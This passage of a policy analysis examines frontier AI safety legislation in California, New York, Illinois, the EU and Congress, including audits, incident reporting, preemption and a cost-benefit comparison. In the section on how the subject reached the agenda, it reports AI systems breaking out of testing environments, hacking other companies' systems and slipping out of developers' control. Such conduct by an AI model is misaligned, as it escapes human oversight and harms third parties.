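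| Penalties | Up to 10% of the computing cost of training, for a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |

Newsom said in 2024 that he objected to SB 1047 because it would apply strict standards based on a model's size, without enough regard for whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This can't be the whole explanation, since SB 53 also singles out models by size. A bigger change was that SB 53 required less. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill and that it lost provisions on safety and liability.

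Newsom had also asked a group of experts for a report on the abilities and risks of frontier models, which came out in spring 2025. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 53 Signing Message*, he described SB 53 as building on that report. The law protects employees who disclose serious dangers and requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, according to a summary from the Office of the Governor of California (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. By then, judges had stopped California from enforcing its election deepfake laws against the people and companies that sued. The bill Newsom rejected in September 2024 has therefore arguably led to a more successful law than the deepfake bills he signed that month.

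In 2026 California moved back towards SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. On 9 September he signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of auditors by 2029. Later that month, amid alarm about AI systems that had escaped control, he ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November the state published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards. These were still proposals on 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a risk-management website.

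### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, within two weeks of President Trump's order against state AI laws. Like California's SB 53, it requires frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents to the state, as Babwah Brennen summarises. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

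Illinois went further by requiring annual outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must explain how they assess the risk of disasters, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

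Under the Illinois law, companies must start reporting to the state on 1 January 2027, when whistleblowers also gain protection. Safety frameworks and audits become compulsory a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Dougherty reports that New York requires only one independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the state's law to cover it. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) finds no equivalent to Illinois's yearly audit in California or New York.

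Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, pointed out that the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. If the framework is too weak, a company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. TechNet, an industry group, complained instead that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards to guide them.

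Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, though they have only about 20% of the population. A developer is unlikely to build a separate, less safe model for the other 47 states, so Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Laws have spread slowly, however. Babwah Brennen counted only a handful of such bills in 2026, and apart from Illinois, the closest to a new frontier law was a Connecticut provision that protects whistleblowers.

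### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU regulated frontier models before any American state did, and more strictly in most respects. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including with deliberate attacks, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

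The European Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or order a recall. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a violation in Illinois. California is stricter in one way. It makes companies publish their safety plans, which the AI Act does not, according to UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?*

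The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no special duties for the most capable models. EU lawmakers added them during negotiations after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They seem to have been responding to a new ability that everyone could see, so the change can be explained without any harm to a European politician.

### What Congress has proposed

On 4 June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the year's first major federal proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the federal law would displace state laws on the development of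 AI models for three years. The draft also covered the workforce, AI literacy and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

The preemption clause drew immediate opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Trahan's state urging her to drop such ideas. Its president, former congressman Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum.

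Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and counts five original cosponsors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a company's size:

1. **Every frontier developer**, meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations or begun to, must publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
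2. **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
3. **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

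The last duty would fill the gap that Wisor identified in Illinois. The outside body would have to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, as well as whether the company kept its promises. If the body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The secretary could then suspend a model's development, its release or the developer's internal use of it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing it would require a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

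This would be more power than any state has under its frontier law. But the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on the subjects it covers, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects to this limit on states and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model to be shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

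In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own AI bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account based mostly on unnamed aides. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

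On 19 November, House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but lets states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal | Could the government stop a model? | Effect on state laws | How far it has got |
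|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for limited periods | Displaces state rules on the same subjects | Introduced in the House in July; grew out of the Great American AI Act draft |
| Senate draft | Yes, before release | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation, with no published text in mid-September |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, in an emergency | States may go further | Outline, with the bill itself still to come |

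Days before the draft of the Great American AI Act appeared, President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Babwah Brennen reports that the administration has also restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds, even though it opposes state laws on such models.

### How the subject reached the agenda

The main sponsors of these measures do not appear to have claimed that AI had harmed them personally in a way the measures would prevent. Klobuchar has been the subject of a deepfake video about jeans, but that gives her no particular reason to worry about biological weapons, one of the subjects of the Senate talks.

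Expert warnings better explain the earliest laws. Newsom commissioned a report and signed a bill that drew on it before most of the alarming events that lawmakers now mention. This is close to what the information mechanism predicts, except that he learned about the risk from specialists rather than from his own experience.

The 2026 proposals responded more to what AI systems had begun to do. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, said the dangers were not theoretical, citing an AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too powerful a hacking tool to release to the public. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced in Congress, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment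 "just this week". Four months later, Jacobs complained about models that escape from tests and hack other companies' systems.

These incidents probably did more to speed up the legislation than to start it. SB 53 became law about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The Great American AI Act draft came out in June, before the escape that Houchin mentioned, and Roll Call described it then as "long-expected". Trahan and Obernolte used the incidents to press for faster action, and a release republished by Capitol Releases urges Congress to act "before the next major incident".

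Lawmakers knew about Mythos largely because Anthropic had described it, so the subject's place on the agenda depends partly on what companies choose to reveal. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The letter also mentioned accounts from several whistleblowers. An accident that a company keeps secret can't serve as a focusing event, which is one argument for requiring companies to report accidents.

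The letter's signatories show how broad the campaign for these laws has become. They include Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, and groups that specialise in AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies also signed. Such groups do the organising that, according to Olson's theory, a large, scattered public will struggle to do for itself.

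The AI companies did not unite in opposition. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI did not endorse it, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic argued that many companies already followed such practices voluntarily, and that a law would stop competitors from gaining by hiding risks, according to Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*. A year later, both companies supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI told Illinois senators that it preferred federal rules but could accept matching laws in the three states. Wilson's table predicts a hard fight when a few companies bear the costs. The support of two leading developers helps to explain why Illinois didn't have one, and it may also mean that the law costs them little.

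Public concern gives politicians another reason to act. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll came after the three states had passed their laws, so it can't show that public opinion caused them. It also doesn't show how many people would change their vote over the issue, since someone can be somewhat concerned about extinction and still choose a candidate based on taxes.

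Self-interest is hard to rule out entirely as a motive for these laws, since an AI catastrophe could kill legislators and their children too. But the record spending against state candidates who backed tougher rules gave any politician who thought only of the next election a reason to avoid the subject.

### Has the prediction failed, or are the laws too weak?

Three large states and the EU have passed laws on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, with almost no dissent in Illinois, and several groups in Congress want to go further. The prediction that lawmakers would do too little about future risks is therefore wrong if it means they would ignore such risks until one of them got hurt.

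Congress has not clearly favoured political deepfakes over catastrophic risk either. Klobuchar's bill on deepfakes of federal candidates dates from 2023, but in August 2026 Steptoe's tracker (2026) still listed the current version as only introduced. The FRONTIER Act was introduced within two months of its first public draft.

More states have laws on election deepfakes than on frontier AI models. But one large state's frontier law affects models that people use everywhere, so the number of states with a law is a poor measure of protection.

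Defenders of the current laws, such as AEI, also argue that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A 2024 law that required particular tests might already be useless for the systems of 2026, whereas a company that must publish its safety plan can update the plan and still be held to it.

The opposing view is that these laws amount to neglect given the stakes. The ARI letter describes the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", and argues that transparency will fall short without binding federal standards. American states still mostly let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The maximum fine in Illinois, $3 million, is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. The federal bills would give the government power to stop a dangerous model, but Congress has not passed any of them.

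Which view is right depends mainly on the size of the risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year. A disclosure law would lower it to 0.9% and cost companies $200 million a year. A strict law would lower it to 0.5% but cost $10 billion a year, mostly by delaying products.

| Damage from one catastrophe | Expected damage per year | Net benefit of the disclosure law | Net benefit of the strict law |
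|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | −$199 million | About −$10 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $800 million | −$5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $9.8 billion | $40 billion |

If a catastrophe caused $1 billion in damage, roughly the smallest property loss that the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic, neither law would be worth its cost. At $1 trillion, the disclosure law is the better choice, and a legislature that passes only that law isn't neglecting the risk. At $10 trillion, passing only the disclosure law would forgo about $30 billion of expected benefit every year. People who think human extinction is a serious possibility would put the damage even higher, and for them even the federal bills might be too weak.

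The answer also depends on how well strict rules work. If the strict law lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 12%, its net benefit in the bottom row would fall to $2 billion, and the disclosure law would again be better. So someone can believe the risk is enormous and still defend the current laws if they doubt that regulators know how to reduce it further. AEI's argument about changing technology partly reflects this doubt.

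Even if lawmakers have neglected catastrophic risk, it may not be because they haven't been harmed themselves. The federal disputes over whether to override state laws and who should run safety tests are among people who already want to act. Industry pressure weakened SB 53, and probably would have whatever the legislators had experienced.

Some evidence suggests that other AI issues compete with catastrophic risk for lawmakers' time. Cruz and Klobuchar, who are negotiating the Senate draft, also led the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so a few members do much of the Senate's work on AI. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess. He said he wanted to focus on child safety, not on deepfakes of politicians.
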